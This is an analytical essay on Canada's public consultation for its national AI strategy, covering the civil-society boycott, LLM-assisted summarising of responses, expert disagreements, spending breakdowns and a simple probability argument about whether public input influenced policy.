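Many groups that work on the harms of AI refused to answer the government's questions. They explained why in an open letter published by the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*. More than 160 organisations and experts signed it, according to ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI*.

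The signatories wanted the government to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, rewrite the survey in more neutral language, and add task force members who could speak for people harmed by AI. They said small organisations could not write a serious response on such a complicated subject in 30 days. They also noted that Solomon had already said he would move away from "over-indexing" on preventing harm. They called the consultation "a facade for manufacturing consent for a harmful preordained agenda".

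Later events support the complaint about time. Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the government had originally given the task force about a month as well, but did not publish the task force's reports until early February. The public got no extension. The strategy was due by the end of 2025 and came out on 4 June 2026, so the government could have accepted the public's answers until 2 February and still had four months to read them.

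The critics held their own People's Consultation in early 2026, with a guide for communities that wanted to organise local discussions. It attracted 65 submissions, which the organisers sent to the prime minister and two other ministers on 30 March, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). Several were about lost jobs and income. One group wanted to tax companies that benefit from AI, and an association of Muslim lawyers wanted the government to assess the effects of its own AI systems on human rights. The submissions arrived only weeks before the government announced the six pillars of its strategy in April, so they had little time to influence it.

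Only 2% of respondents to the official consultation were privacy advocates or legal professionals, and the boycott by such groups can only have reduced that share. If they had all answered, however, the government could have cited their participation as evidence that it had consulted widely. Groups deciding whether to take part have to guess whether their answers are more likely to change the policy or to make it look legitimate.

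### How software summarised the answers

The ministry used a commercial survey tool and language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to analyse the answers. The models cleaned up the text and sorted it into themes and subthemes, and staff checked the results at several stages. Some of the models' output went into the published summary, sometimes word for word, whereas juries reorganised the groups produced by the Dutch software.

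ISED reports that the system put at least 90% of answers into the right category. This is good enough for common themes, but the system could still miss a rare request. Suppose 1,000 of the 64,600 answers asked the government to stop funding generative AI, and the system filed them all under "responsible adoption". Those answers are only about 1.5% of the total, so the system could miss the request completely and still put 98% of answers into the right category. The ministry asked outside researchers for advice, and they suggested a way to improve the search for minority opinions.

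A more basic problem is that the summary doesn't give the number of people who held each view. Respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract talented researchers, and concerns about hasty deployment were "widespread", but either could mean 10% of them or 60%. When journalists asked how the ministry had weighted the answers, the minister's office did not explain. BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, an opinion piece, argues that using AI so opaquely is a poor way to build public trust in it, one of the strategy's aims.

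The ministry published the answers, which allowed journalists to search them for their own lists of keywords on four themes for BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*. Words about economic growth appeared in 35% of entries, ethical harms in 32%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%. The journalists concluded that Canadians were about as worried about harm as they were interested in economic benefits, and that productivity mattered less to them than the official summary suggested.

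The criticism about productivity is partly unfair. BetaKit notes that the summary put productive uses of AI second in its list of themes, but the list follows the order of the questionnaire. The keywords are also crude. An answer saying that privacy rules hurt start-ups would count as worry about ethical harms because it contains the word "privacy". The word "environment" is a particular problem because one of the government's questions was about the "business enabling environment". If the keyword list included "environment" by itself, some answers about taxes may have counted as concern about the natural environment.

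The questions favored economic growth, however, because a person asked how to help AI companies grow will probably mention growth, whatever they care about most. None of the questions were about the environment, yet respondents raised it often enough that the ministry described it in its summary as a major concern for many of them. People who raise a subject unprompted probably care about it, so concern about the environment may be higher than a comparison of the percentages suggests.

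### Two machine summaries of the same advice

The ministry ran the task force's 32 reports through the same process. Law professor Michael Geist thought the result left out the experts' disagreements, and tested this by giving all the reports to ChatGPT and another AI tool. According to his *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026), the reports bluntly blamed slow government purchasing and a shortage of Canadian investment for the country's failure to turn research into large companies. The official summary softened these criticisms and presented every goal as equally important. It also made regulation look settled, though some experts wanted new rules quickly and others feared that broad rules would hurt Canadian firms.

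Geist's evidence is also a machine summary, so it has some of the same weaknesses. The two summaries differ because the ministry asked for common themes, while Geist asked for disagreements as well. Even so, the ChatGPT summary in Geist's *Synthesis of Common Themes Across 32 AI Task Force Submissions* (2026) reports "a striking level of consensus on diagnosis" and describes the differences over policy as narrower.

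A human reading supports Geist on the main point. A BetaKit reporter read all 348 pages and found that the experts agreed on the problems but made varied and sometimes conflicting suggestions. Mary Wells, a dean of engineering, wanted an independent AI regulator and a ban on the riskiest uses. Daniel Debow, who chairs a group that campaigns for economic growth, wanted rules to be "clear and lightweight" and opposed reviving an earlier AI bill that lapsed in parliament. Adam Keating, who runs a software company, thought the state's development bank should stop investing directly in start-ups, while another executive, Michael Serbinis, proposed new investment funds worth $9 billion.

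When advisers disagree, any decision by the government will match the advice of some of them. A summary that hides the disagreement makes the government's choice look like the experts' choice, so it is harder to judge how much influence the experts had.

### What people asked for and what the strategy paid for

The table compares six common requests in the ministry's summary with the task force's advice and the strategy.

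| Subject | Public replies | Task force | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Build facilities under Canadian control | Largely the same | A public supercomputer, and cheaper computing for smaller companies |
| Health care | Make it a priority, with strong safeguards | Use AI to cut waiting times | A $200 million programme to improve health, and money for health data |
| AI literacy | Teach everyone, in schools and later in life | Largely the same | Free basic courses |
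| Regulation | Independent audits, penalties and strict liability for harm | Divided | New privacy and online safety laws, and a certificate for trustworthy products |
| Artists and writers | Require consent and fair payment for use of their work | Not a main theme | $50 million to help creators use AI |
| Environment | Limit the energy and water that data centres use | Use Canada's cheap, clean energy as an advantage | A promise to link data centres to clean energy |

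The government did what the public asked on most subjects where the experts agreed, but it did less where the public wanted to restrict companies. The treatment of artists is the clearest example. Many respondents objected to companies using creative work without permission or payment, and the government responded with a programme to help artists use AI themselves. OpenMedia's *Canada’s Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest* describes one campaign group's requests, which included fair compensation for creators and stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, neither of which is in the strategy.

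According to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (2026), the strategy includes C$2.3 billion (about US$1.6 billion) in spending. The next table breaks this down, using figures from the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). The table excludes loans from the state's development bank and money the strategy attributes to earlier budgets. All amounts from here on are in Canadian dollars.

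| Purpose | Millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for small and medium-sized companies | 700 | 30% |
| Investment fund for growing technology companies | 500 | 21% |
| Regional programmes to help businesses adopt and sell AI | 500 | 21% |
| Health outcomes and health data | 400 | 17% |
| Turning research at the national AI institutes into products | 130 | 6% |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 | 2% |
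| Creators' use of AI | 50 | 2% |
| Digital skills for schoolchildren | 30 | 1% |

The total is $2.36 billion, close to BetaKit's figure. It counts two $100 million health data projects separately from the $200 million programme to improve health outcomes, although the strategy doesn't make clear whether they are separate. The table leaves out projects without a stated price, such as the supercomputer.

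More than three quarters of this money helps companies build, sell or adopt AI, and 2% goes to the Safety Institute, which studies the risks of AI and evaluates models. Spending is a bad measure of how seriously a government takes regulation, so we can't conclude from this split that the government ignored the public's worries. A law that makes companies liable for harm, for example, might cost the state almost nothing even if it costs the companies a great deal. We have to look at the laws to judge whether the public got the protection it asked for.

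The strategy was vague about laws. The government promised to strengthen privacy, protect children online and make chatbots safe, but did not say what the rules would be or propose an independent AI regulator. Conservatives and independent experts called the strategy "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026). Critics in National Magazine's *Canada's AI strategy* said it was similarly vague about the environment and Indigenous peoples' control of their own data.

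The literacy programme shows that a government can meet a popular request cheaply. *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy* (Friesen, 2026) reports that the programme received the money in September 2026 to offer free courses to up to a million students and more than 50,000 teachers, which is about $12 a person. That won't pay for much teaching, but the government can truthfully say that it acted on a request from both the public and the experts.

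### When officials already wanted what the public asked for

Canada had chosen its largest AI investment before it consulted the public. The 2024 budget committed $2 billion to domestic computing, according to a question in the Senate of Canada. The 2025 budget provided $925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure, according to *Carney's budget reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'* (Lewis, 2025). The government presented that budget on 4 November, four days after the consultation closed and three months before it published a summary of the answers.

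The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, calculates in *Reflections on Canada's 2025 Federal Budget* (2025) that almost 90% of the budget's direct funding for AI came from earlier announcements. The Dais took this as a good sign, because the government seemed to be waiting for the consultation before starting new programmes. That interpretation is fair, but the earlier announcements also mean that respondents who asked for Canadian-controlled computing were asking for something the government had been planning for more than a year.

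A simple calculation shows how weak a match of this kind is as evidence of influence. Imagine that the government either follows the public's requests or ignores them, and that before reading its strategy we think the two equally likely. A government that follows requests will certainly fund computing. One that ignores them will fund it with a probability of, say, 95%, because it already wants to. When we learn that the government has funded computing, the probability that it follows requests becomes

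1 ÷ (1 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

So we have learned almost nothing about whether the government follows requests. A request that officials had shown no sign of favouring, such as payment for artists, is better evidence. Suppose a government that follows requests would propose such payment half the time, because it can't do everything, and one that ignores them would propose it 5% of the time. If the strategy had included payment for artists, the probability that the government follows requests would have risen from 50% to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 91%. The strategy did not include it, so the probability falls to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 34%.

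The exact numbers are invented, but we clearly learn more from the surprising requests than from the expected ones. In Canada, the requests that went against the government's plans mostly failed, which suggests the public had little influence on the main decisions. People may still have persuaded the government to spend more on something officials already liked, or to drop an unpopular idea that was never made public.

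At least $1.25 billion of the strategy's money, more than half, goes to programmes that already existed, including the Safety Institute, the regional programmes and the fund that gives companies access to computing. The outline also changed little. When the government opened the consultation, it asked about adopting AI, building up Canadian companies, domestic infrastructure, and trust, skills and safety. Five of the strategy's six pillars cover these topics, and the sixth is about international alliances. This resembles Mosse's worry about villagers who ask for what the agency already offers.

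The experts may have had more success, because some of their specific ideas appear in the strategy. Cari Covent, a technology executive, proposed "AI Mission Canada" programmes in important industries and gave shorter hospital waits as an example. Ajay Agrawal, an economist, wanted a few ambitious projects, each with a single goal, and also mentioned waiting times. The government then announced an AI Missions Program, which would start with health care and might aim to shorten emergency-room waits. Debow suggested letting investors postpone tax on profits they reinvest in Canadian companies, and in the strategy the government told the finance department to look for ways to encourage such reinvestment.

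I think the AI Missions Program is the most likely case of redirection in the strategy, though the experts may have been repeating an idea officials had discussed with them. Respondents to the public consultation also asked for research organised around public needs. If the government published its drafts from before October 2025, readers could see whether the programme was already in them.

Some of the promised protections may have had another cause. While the government was writing the strategy, Canadians learned that OpenAI had flagged the ChatGPT account of the person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Solomon met OpenAI to demand better safety measures, and several submissions to the People's Consultation mentioned the case. After that, the government would probably have promised to make chatbots safe even if nobody had answered the survey.

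### Young people's forums

Very few of the respondents who gave their age were young, but a separate project, Gen(Z)AI, consulted young people at greater length. Between November 2025 and April 2026, it ran an online discussion and held forums in Toronto, Montréal, Vancouver and Halifax, where young people discussed AI with experts. The participants wanted AI systems to put privacy, safety, transparency, accountability and human well-being first.

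These priorities are close to the public's worries in the official consultation. They are harder to dismiss as uninformed, because the participants had heard from experts and from one another. But the framing probably influenced the result here as well. The organisers asked participants to imagine a "fair, safe, and inclusive AI future", while the government asked how Canada could produce industrial champions, and each got many answers that fitted its question.

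The forums ended the same month the government announced its pillars, and the strategy doesn't mention the forums. It promises Canadians "a meaningful voice in the public debates" about AI but doesn't give residents a vote on any project. A vote would suit the health programme, where the government lists several things AI might do, including making it easier to see a family doctor, shortening emergency-room waits and reducing doctors' paperwork. Patients could rank these goals without technical knowledge, and the government could commit in advance to starting with the one they rank highest.

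### The 2026 budget

The November 2026 budget was the first since the government read the public's answers. It offers financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity and funding for digital regulation and AI governance, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026). The funding for regulation and governance is closer to what worried respondents had asked for than most of the June strategy was, though its effect will depend on what the regulators are allowed to do.

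*Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the government also plans to spend $1 billion on adopting AI in its own departments while cutting the public service by 10% by 2029. Respondents wanted AI to improve public services, but they also wanted it to support workers rather than replace them. The cuts may have other causes, and the government could use AI mainly to help the staff who remain. Still, a summary that left out respondents' concern for workers would make this spending appear to match what they asked for.
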